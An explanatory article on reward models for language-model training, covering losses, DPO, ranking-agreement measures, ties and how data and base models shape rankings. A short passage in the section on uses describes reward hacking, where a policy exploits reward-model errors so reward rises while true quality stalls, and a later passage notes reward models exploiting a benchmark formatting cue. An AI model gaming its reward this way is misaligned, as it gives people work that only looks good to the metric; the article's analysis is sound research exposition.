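# Reward-model ensembles and the agreement of reward rankings across training losses and datasets

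## What is a reward model, and how is agreement between two of them measured?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. It stands in for human judgment in the later stages of building a language model, when training needs far more judgments than people could supply. The policy is the language model that writes the responses and that developers are trying to improve. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, list three uses of reward models: selecting data, training the policy, and ranking finished responses when the language model is in use.

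Because all of this depends on the reward model's scores, it matters whether another reward model would rank the responses the same way. Benchmarks usually count how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score, but two models can reach the same count by getting different pairs right. If each orders 75% of a set of pairs correctly, they could agree on anywhere from 50% to 100% of the pairs, and they would agree on 62.5% if their errors were independent. Measuring their actual agreement requires comparing their rankings directly.

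### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from a pretrained language model, called the base model. Its final layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers replace that layer with a small linear one, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard design. Zhong and colleagues call such models discriminative. Their survey also covers generative reward models, which write a verdict as text, and implicit ones, which use the policy's own probabilities as the reward.

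Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated. Keeping all pairs from a prompt together in one training step solved the problem. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so some disagreement between reward models may reflect disagreement among people.

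To turn pairs into a training signal, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ for prompt x as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and a deficit of two points gives 12%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's actual choice. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it is

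loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over the dataset. A pair that the model orders correctly with a two-point lead costs 0.13, and one that it orders wrongly by two points costs 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Other losses exist, among them a regression loss that fits an annotator's absolute rating of each response.

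### The constant that the loss leaves free

Take any reward model r and add to its scores a number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For any preference pair,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the reward only through this difference, so the probability and the loss stay the same on every pair for any choice of C. This holds because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. No amount of this kind of preference data can therefore determine whether the responses to one prompt should score higher, as a group, than the responses to another.

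The InstructGPT team dealt with this freedom by shifting all scores by one fixed amount, so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero. That fixes the overall level but not the differences from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models by taking the median or the minimum of their scores, so it also has to fix the constant for each prompt. Otherwise, if one model adds ten points to every response to some prompt, its score will never be the minimum there, however bad the response. The paper adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls that sum toward zero and so fixes the constant.

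### Three uses

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain its purpose: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Without such a brake the policy can gain reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as reward hacking or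 overoptimization.

Best-of-n doesn't require training the policy, but the policy must write n responses to a prompt for each one delivered. The reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selection also moves the output away from what the policy would normally write, though not far. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of log n − (n−1)/n on the KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

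The third use is to label preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) follows a common method, which samples five responses from the policy, marks the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discards the other three.

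The DPO loss itself comes out of the reinforcement-learning objective. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known form of the policy that maximizes that objective,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it at reasonable cost. But the term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. It is a C(x), and it cancels when one puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

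loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Each DPO training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's implicit reward currently orders wrongly. The free constant C(x) makes DPO possible, although it causes problems for ensembles. It also does not change the best policy in reinforcement learning, because adding C(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor.

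The three uses depend on different features of the reward model's scores. Best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response, and the DPO recipe uses only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so two reward models with identical rankings can train different policies.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose model A gives five responses to one prompt scores of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 1, and model B gives them scores of 6, 8, 5, 2 and 3.

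| Response | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that both models rank in the same order. Five responses make ten pairs. A and B disagree on two of those pairs (responses 1 and 2, and responses 4 and 5), so their pairwise agreement is 8 out of 10.

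Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, here (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), a paper on scoring machine translation, gives the derivation. By this formula, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers would correspond to a tau of about 0.45.

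Spearman correlation is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one response that moves far lowers the correlation more than several that move a little, as *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, notes when comparing it with tau.

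Top-1 agreement is how often two models pick the same response as the best of a set. On this prompt they disagree, because A ranks response 1 first and B ranks response 2 first. They also disagree about the worst, which is response 5 for A and response 4 for B. In best-of-5, the user would get a different answer depending on the model. The DPO recipe would produce the pair "1 over 5" from A and "2 over 4" from B. These pairs have no response in common, so the policy would learn from different texts even though the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The pairs do not contradict each other, since B also scores response 1 above response 5 and A also scores response 2 above response 4.

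A third model, C, scores the five responses 9, 4, 7, 6 and 1. Its tau with A is also 0.6, because it reverses two pairs. Its Spearman correlation with A is 0.7, lower than B's, because response 2 has dropped two places. But C has the same best and worst responses as A, so it would yield the same DPO pair. For building pairs from those two extremes, C is a much better substitute for A than B is, despite its lower Spearman correlation.

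A single prompt with five responses gives only a coarse measure of agreement, because tau can change only in steps of 0.2. Researchers compute the measures for each prompt and average them. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) does this when comparing a policy's ranking of five responses with a reward model's. The paper also reports how often the complete order matches, which is a much stricter test because two random orders of five responses have a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

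Interpreting top-1 agreement requires knowing the number of responses, n, because chance agreement is 1/n. Eisenstein and colleagues measured top-1 agreement for summarization reward models pretrained with different random seeds. For their largest models, it was 0.78 with two responses (chance 0.50), 0.40 with sixteen (chance 0.06) and 0.26 with sixty-four (chance 0.02). With sixteen responses, the models agreed far more often than chance but still usually chose different top responses.

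Whole-list measures can give inconsistent results on five responses, as the example shows, but the choice among them seems to matter less on very long lists. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares released reward models by the scores they give to large sets of very short responses. It uses Kendall's tau, Spearman correlation and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, and finds highly consistent results across the three.

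### Ties

Reward models sometimes give two responses the same score, a case not covered so far. Haldar and colleagues had five model configurations answer each of several thousand prompts and scored the answers with Skywork Reward V2, a publicly released reward model. Of the 3,854 complete sets of five responses, 444 (11.52%) contained an exact tie.

The ties occurred because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. The numbers this format can represent are 1/16 apart between 8 and 16, and 1/8 apart between 16 and 32. The median reward in this dataset was 14.56. Two responses that would have scored 14.55 and 14.58 at higher precision both score 14.5625. The share of tied sets looks large partly because each set contains ten pairs, and one tied pair is enough for the set to count as tied. If every affected set had just one tied pair,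 about 1.2% of all pairs would be tied.

Coarser scales produce many more ties. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, reports that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties in more than 40 to 60% of cases. The benchmark's own reward models, which return decimals, tied in at most 1.14% of cases.

When responses tie for the top score, the winner of best-of-n depends on how the software breaks ties, and it may return whichever tied response comes first in the list. Ties also break the simple relation between the measures. Suppose model B had scored response 1 at 8 instead of 6, level with response 2. A and B would then order eight pairs alike and one oppositely, with one pair tied in B. B recovers 8 of 10 pairs if A is the reference, but A recovers 8 of 9 if B is the reference, because the tied pair drops out. Tau-b, the version of Kendall's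 tau that corrects for ties, divides C − D by √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)], where C and D are the numbers of pairs ordered alike and oppositely, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second. Here that gives 7/√(9 × 10), or about 0.74. When scores have many ties, an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used to handle them.

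A tie is correct, however, when two responses are equally good. *Ties Matter* (2023), another study of translation metrics, criticizes existing versions of tau for giving no credit for correctly predicted ties. In its example, one metric misjudges 1 of 15 pairs and another misjudges 6, yet the tau variants give the first a similar or lower score. The reward-model benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a separate section for questions with several correct answers. A reward model does well in that section if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers.

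Haldar and colleagues wanted rankings with a clear order, so they removed the tied sets. They also removed another 1,131 sets in which two neighboring responses were less than 0.5 apart, leaving 2,279. Near-ties were more than twice as common as exact ties, and a small change to the reward model is enough to reverse the order of two responses that close.

### Ranking responses and ranking prompts

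All of these measures compare the order of responses to one prompt. Reward scores can also rank the prompts themselves. Xiao and colleagues sample ten responses to each prompt, average their rewards, and treat a low average as a sign that the prompt is hard for the policy. A Spearman correlation between two reward models' rankings of prompts looks just like the figures above, but it measures agreement about which prompts are hard rather than which responses are better.

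Two reward models can rank the responses to each prompt identically and still disagree about which prompt is harder, because adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose one model scores three responses to a first prompt 3, 2 and 1, and three responses to a second prompt 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 2 and 5, so the first prompt counts as harder. A second model gives the same scores, except that it adds 4 to each score under the first prompt. That raises the first prompt's average to 6, so the second prompt now counts as harder. Two models can also agree on a prompt's average score but rank its responses in opposite orders, as with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3. A correlation computed over the pooled scores of many prompts mixes the two kinds of agreement, and a high value may come mostly from differences between prompts.

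The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced makes the scores of different models comparable by pushing the rewards for every prompt toward the same center. It does not make scores comparable between prompts, because it tends to erase the differences in average reward that a difficulty ranking needs. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses do not have the problem of an arbitrary constant in their scores. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding one would move the scores away from the ratings they are supposed to match.

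## How does the training loss change a reward model's rankings?

The training loss determines which errors a reward model is penalized for most. Real labels conflict, and a model trained on a few thousand examples has to generalize from them. Models trained on the same data with different losses can resolve the conflicts differently and so produce different rankings. If labels never conflicted and the model could fit them all, most of the usual losses would produce the same ranking of responses to each prompt.

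### Losses on preference pairs

Write Δ for the gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) between the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), keeps falling as the gap grows, and it treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators also grade the strength m of each preference: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They tested two losses that use this grade:

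margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2 models. It gives a "much better" pair with a reward gap of 3 the same loss that the regular version gives a pair with a gap of 0. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a pair affects the reward gap Δ during training. It is σ(−Δ) for the regular loss, σ(m − Δ) for the margin loss and mσ(−Δ) for the scaled loss. For a "much better" pair (m = 3) that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 1, the values are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.81. If the model instead has the pair wrong by 3 points, they are 0.95, 1.00 and 2.86. The margin loss keeps widening the gap on pairs that are already in the right order, but its slope never exceeds 1 in size. The scaled loss's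 slope can approach 3 on the pairs with the strongest preferences. Wang and colleagues expect this to help with labeling errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones.

Changing the training loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose a reward model has one adjustable number, w, which it adds to the score of the longer response in each pair. Annotators slightly prefer the longer response in three training pairs and much prefer the shorter one in two others. The regular loss weights all five pairs equally and is lowest at w = log(3/2), about 0.41, so longer responses rank first. The margin loss is lowest at almost the same value, 0.40, because the gradient from each strong pair cannot exceed 1 in size. The scaled loss counts each strong pair three times, giving a total weight of six against three, and is lowest at w = log(3/6), about −0.69, so shorter responses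 rank first.

### Losses on single responses

A regression loss uses a rating s that an annotator gave to one response:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

To see how it affects rankings, take two responses to the same prompt and call the model's errors on them e₁ and e₂. Then

e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ − e₂)² + ½(e₁ + e₂)².

The first term is the error in the reward gap between the two responses, and only this term affects their order. The second is the error in their shared level, and it sets the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, regression also penalizes a gap that is too large. In the example above, if the ratings differ by 1 in the slight pairs and by 3 in the strong ones, the gap term is lowest at w = −0.6, so regression ranks shorter responses higher, as the scaled loss does.

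Ratings miss some distinctions that preferences capture. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would give both responses in such a pair the same score.

Some regression models predict several ratings at once and combine them into one reward:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y).

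The HelpSteer2 dataset has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) use a grid search to find the attribute weights that correctly order the most held-out preference pairs. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, replaces these fixed weights with wₖ(x), which a small network computes from the prompt x. Its developers trained that network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

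Changing the weights on the predicted ratings can change a ranking even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose one response has predicted ratings of 3.5 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, and another has 3.2 and 1. If only helpfulness is weighted, the first response ranks higher. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity has a weight of −0.25, the totals are 2.75 and 2.95, so the second ranks higher.

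Binary classification turns preference pairs into labels on single responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, label every chosen response a win and every rejected response a loss, and train an ordinary classifier on them. With the standard classification loss, each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺)) − log σ(−r(x, y⁻)),

and the classifier's raw score r serves as the reward. This loss is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss on the same pair, because (1 + e^(−r⁺))(1 + e^(r⁻)) is larger than 1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores. The difference matters when both responses are on the same side of zero. If the chosen response scores −1 and the rejected one −3, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13, but the classification loss is 1.36 because the chosen response counts as a predicted loser.

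Classification can also teach a model the wrong order for responses that annotators never compared. Suppose a prompt has four responses in descending order of quality, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The classifier is trained to label the second response a loser and the third a winner, which pushes it toward ranking the third above the second. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for that pair, so their order depends on what the model learns from other comparisons.

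### Judges that write a verdict

A generative judge reads the prompt and both responses, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict such as "Response 1 is better". Developers train it as they would train any language model, by raising the probability of each token in a human-written example:

loss = −Σ log π(wₜ | x, y₁, y₂, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Explanations in Wang and colleagues' data are about 100 words long, so much of this loss depends on the wording of the critique and only part on which response wins.

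Without the critique, the judge is close to a Bradley-Terry model. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a judge to answer only "A" or "B". If Z_A and Z_B are the model's raw scores for those two tokens, the loss when A is the right answer is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but each score depends on both responses. The paper also uses label smoothing, which gives the wrong answer a small target probability ε and adds ε(Z_A − Z_B) to the loss. The total loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for the paper's ε of 0.1, and widening the gap further raises it.

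A judge that compares two responses at a time may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, it might prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. To score one response, *GRAM* compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages its two probabilities of winning.

### Several losses on one dataset

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses so they could compare regression fairly with Bradley-Terry training. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The table gives accuracy in percent. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

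| Training loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
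| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Judge, critique then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Judge, verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The five models that return a score and start directly from Llama have overall results within 1.5 points of each other. Their scores differ more in individual categories, ranging from 78.5 to 85.5 on Chat-Hard, which compares good responses with great ones, from 90.5 to 94.6 on Safety, and from 94.8 to 97.9 on Reasoning. Regular Bradley-Terry has the best Reasoning score of the five and the worst Safety score.

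The scaled loss did about as well as regression, while the regular and margin losses did worse. The small example with w shows one possible reason, since the scaled and regression losses there let strong preferences outweigh a larger number of slight ones. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as the loss makes full use of preference strength.

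The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss is too small to show which is better. The team chose the reported checkpoint for each loss by its RewardBench score. They later removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The retrained model scored 93.3.

The training data also differed across losses. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two rated responses each. For the Bradley-Terry models, the team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or showed no clear preference, which left 6,766 training pairs. The labels differed too, with one group of models trained on ratings and the other on preferences.

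One of the paper's follow-up experiments comes closer to isolating the loss. The team turned the ratings into preference pairs and used them to continue training the helpfulness regression model with the scaled loss. The model's overall score fell from 93.0 to 92.9, and its category scores stayed the same except for Reasoning, which fell by 0.2 points. Training on real preference labels instead raised the overall score to 93.7. This suggests that the improvement came more from new information in the preferences than from the change of loss. The experiment is weak evidence about the loss itself, though, because a model that starts from a trained regression model may not change much with further training.

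The order of training mattered too. Regression that started from a Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2. The team attributes this to very large errors at the start of regression, because the Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4.

Writing a critique made the judge less accurate. The version that learned only the verdict scored 90.0 and the version with full critiques scored 88.1, with most of the difference in Reasoning. Training on up to three critiques per pair instead of one raised Chat-Hard from 71.7 to 82.2, so a shortage of examples probably contributed to the lower accuracy.

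### A much larger gap on smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two sets of labels with 40 smaller base models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry with 37 of the models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. With Google's gemma-2-9b-it, for example, regression scored 88.1 and Bradley-Terry 72.3.

The paper suggests that the gap narrows for stronger base models and could close at 70 billion parameters, which would fit the earlier result. Its scores do not show this trend. The gap for gemma-2-9b-it, one of the paper's examples of a strong model, is 15.8 points, above the average. Regression leads by an average of 5.3 points on the nine base models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 15.3 points on the other 31. Very small models do poorly with either loss, which leaves less room for a gap.

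Failed training is a better explanation for many of the low scores. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the Bradley-Terry model scored 56.7 on Chat, while the regression version scored 94.1. Guessing gives 50, so the Bradley-Terry model had learned very little from its data. Ahrabian and colleagues also saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The models trained with the two losses also received different amounts of training. The Bradley-Terry models went through 6,766 pairs once in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models went through about 20,000 rated responses twice, or roughly 625 updates if each response counts as one example. Each response also had five ratings, compared with a single choice for each pair. The 70-billion-parameter models had a similar imbalance and showed no such gap, so the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation,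 though a larger model may need fewer examples. Training one small base model with each loss for the same number of updates would help to settle the question.

Regression on ratings looks like the safer choice for a developer with a small base model and a few thousand labeled examples. The experiment provides much less evidence about how models trained with the two losses rank responses when both have trained successfully.

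### Classification and noisy labels

Sun and colleagues held the responses and labels fixed while they changed the loss, so their test is cleaner. They argue that choosing the best response requires only the right order of scores. The Bradley-Terry loss also trains the model to predict the probability of each preference, which may be harder than necessary. The argument applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, where the differences between scores also matter.

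To test the idea, they trained small networks as reward models on fixed numerical representations of responses from six language models. An existing reward model, called the gold model, labeled the training pairs. In each pair, it preferred the response it scored higher with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two gold scores and a lower β means noisier labels. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the gold score improved.

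Classification generally did better than Bradley-Terry, even with the same network architecture. Its performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. More than 10% of human labels are probably wrong. If every pair had a right answer and the InstructGPT labelers erred independently at the same rate, their level of agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%.

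These results come from small networks and simulated annotators, so full-size reward models may behave differently. Still, they show that label quality can affect which loss works better, even when the prompts and responses stay the same.

Sun and colleagues also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. In their experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes on them. Such comparisons would also fix the constant that same-prompt pairs leave undetermined. However, the simulation may overstate the benefit. If the gold model was trained on same-prompt pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, the differences between its scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary. Cross-prompt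 comparisons may also be much harder for people than for a scoring model.

### Newer comparisons on shared data

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings with pairwise training. For each response, its model assigns a probability to every whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The loss is −log P(s⁺ > s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are ratings drawn from the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses. The final reward is the average rating. Training an identical 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

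The paper also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several losses and tested it on 500 role-play questions with five to ten responses each. After training on a mix of role-play and general data, the margin loss ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly and the ordinal loss 74.4%. But the ordinal loss put a good response at the top more often, on 54.1% of questions against 53.4%. The two measures therefore favored different losses, though the difference at the top is only three or four questions and could easily be chance.

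The comparison between judges and scoring models also depends on the test. *GRAM* trained both kinds on the same preference data. The scoring model did better on new examples from the same source, while the judge did better on RewardBench, by 5.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But in the 70-billion-parameter experiment, the verdict-only judge scored 1.5 points below regular Bradley-Terry. *GRAM* used up to 400,000 examples and the 70-billion-parameter experiment used fewer than 7,000, which may explain part of the reversal.

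### What accuracy reveals about agreement

On a pair with one right answer, two reward models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let a and b be their accuracies, and let q be the share of pairs that both get wrong. The first model errs alone on 1 − a − q of the pairs and the second on 1 − b − q, so

disagreement = (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 2q.

Suppose two models have accuracies a and b, and both are wrong on a share q of the pairs. Since q cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, they disagree on at least |a − b| of the pairs. If the accuracies add up to at least 100%, q can be zero, so they disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs.

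The models trained with helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley-Terry have accuracies of 93.0% and 92.7%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 14.3% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau between 0.99 and 0.71 on these pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 13.3%, which is close to the maximum because two accurate models would then rarely be wrong on the same pair. On Chat-Hard alone, the range is 0.7% to 32.3%, so the two losses could order almost a third of the difficult pairs differently despite nearly equal accuracy.

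Category scores can raise the minimum possible disagreement between two models. Regular and margin Bradley-Terry both scored 91.5 overall, which alone would allow perfect agreement. But their scores differ by 0.5 points on Chat, 1.8 on Chat-Hard, 4.1 on Safety and 3.1 on Reasoning. Averaged the way RewardBench averages its categories, these differences mean that the two models disagree on at least 2.4% of the benchmark. The most they could disagree on is 17%. The two gemma-2-9b-it models scored 88.1 and 72.3, so they disagree on between 15.8% and 39.6% of the benchmark. The change of loss and labels therefore certainly altered many of their rankings.

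These studies report accuracy or the quality of the selected response, but not agreement, so q remains unknown. The released models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* differ in several ways, so we can't isolate the effect of the loss from the correlations between them.

Measuring that effect would require training one base model on the same labels with each loss and counting how often the resulting models choose the same response. Each loss would also need several runs with different random seeds, because two runs with the same loss can disagree. A first estimate for the models in the table above would need no new training, because q can be calculated from the records of which pairs each model got right, which were used to compute the accuracy scores.

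## How do the training data, the base model and the random seed change the rankings?

Reward models trained with the same loss can differ in their preference data, base model and random seed. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights of new layers and the order of the examples. Researchers have directly measured ranking agreement across seeds and across base models, though for base models they mostly used very short responses. Most of the evidence on training data is about accuracy or specific biases rather than ranking agreement.

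### Training data

Preference labels reflect the instructions annotators receive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, covering general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Annotators of code were asked to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and annotators of the multilingual part had to penalize responses in the wrong language. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore rank a well-commented program above an equally correct one without comments. The older HelpSteer2 preferences left out code and multilingual prompts, so a model trained on them has to generalize from other data when it scores responses to such prompts.

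The strength of the grades also differs between groups of annotators. One company's annotators graded the general, science and code parts, and they mostly chose "better" for one response or the other. A second company's annotators graded the multilingual part, and their grades cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced responses closer in quality. In either case, the difference affects any loss that uses preference strength. On the scale from −3 to 3, the typical size of a grade (its root mean square) is about 2.0 in the general part and 1.7 in the multilingual part, so the scaled Bradley-Terry loss would give the average general pair more weight.

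Filtering removes some information too. Each comparison had three to five annotators, and the team kept the three grades closest to one another. It dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Agreement among the remaining grades is high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this partly reflects the removal of outliers. The team also left pairs with a rounded average of zero out of reward-model training, so reward models aren't trained directly on pairs that people judge about equal. A reward model still scores both responses in such a pair, and their order depends on what it learned from other pairs, on its base model and on chance.

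Some datasets use a language model as the annotator, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used preference datasets from 2023 that GPT-4 labeled. GPT-4 orders only 86.0% of RewardBench pairs correctly, and it tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Reward models trained on its labels can learn the same preference.

In a controlled experiment, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026, *From Constitutions to Control*) trained reward models on gender-biased preference labels. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while a reward built from explicit criteria passed much less of it on to the policy. Biased labels can therefore change a standard reward model's rankings in a predictable direction.

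The best scoring models trained on HelpSteer3 start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One reaches 82.4% on RM-Bench and another reaches 73.7% on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks are harder successors to RewardBench. Wang and colleagues report improvements of about 10 points over the best earlier reward models, which means that a new model and the earlier one it beats order at least a tenth of the benchmark's pairs differently. But the new and earlier models also differ in base model, size and training method, so the data may account for only part of the gap.

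Benchmarks can also favor reward models whose training data resembles the test. In RewardBench's math questions, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can get these pairs right by learning to prefer the box, without checking the math. GPT-4 also labeled the better response in some Chat-Hard pairs, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench partly for these reasons, and partly because the best models already scored above 95%.

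### Ten released reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* compares ten released reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 128,000 answers for a Llama model and 256,000 for a Gemma model.

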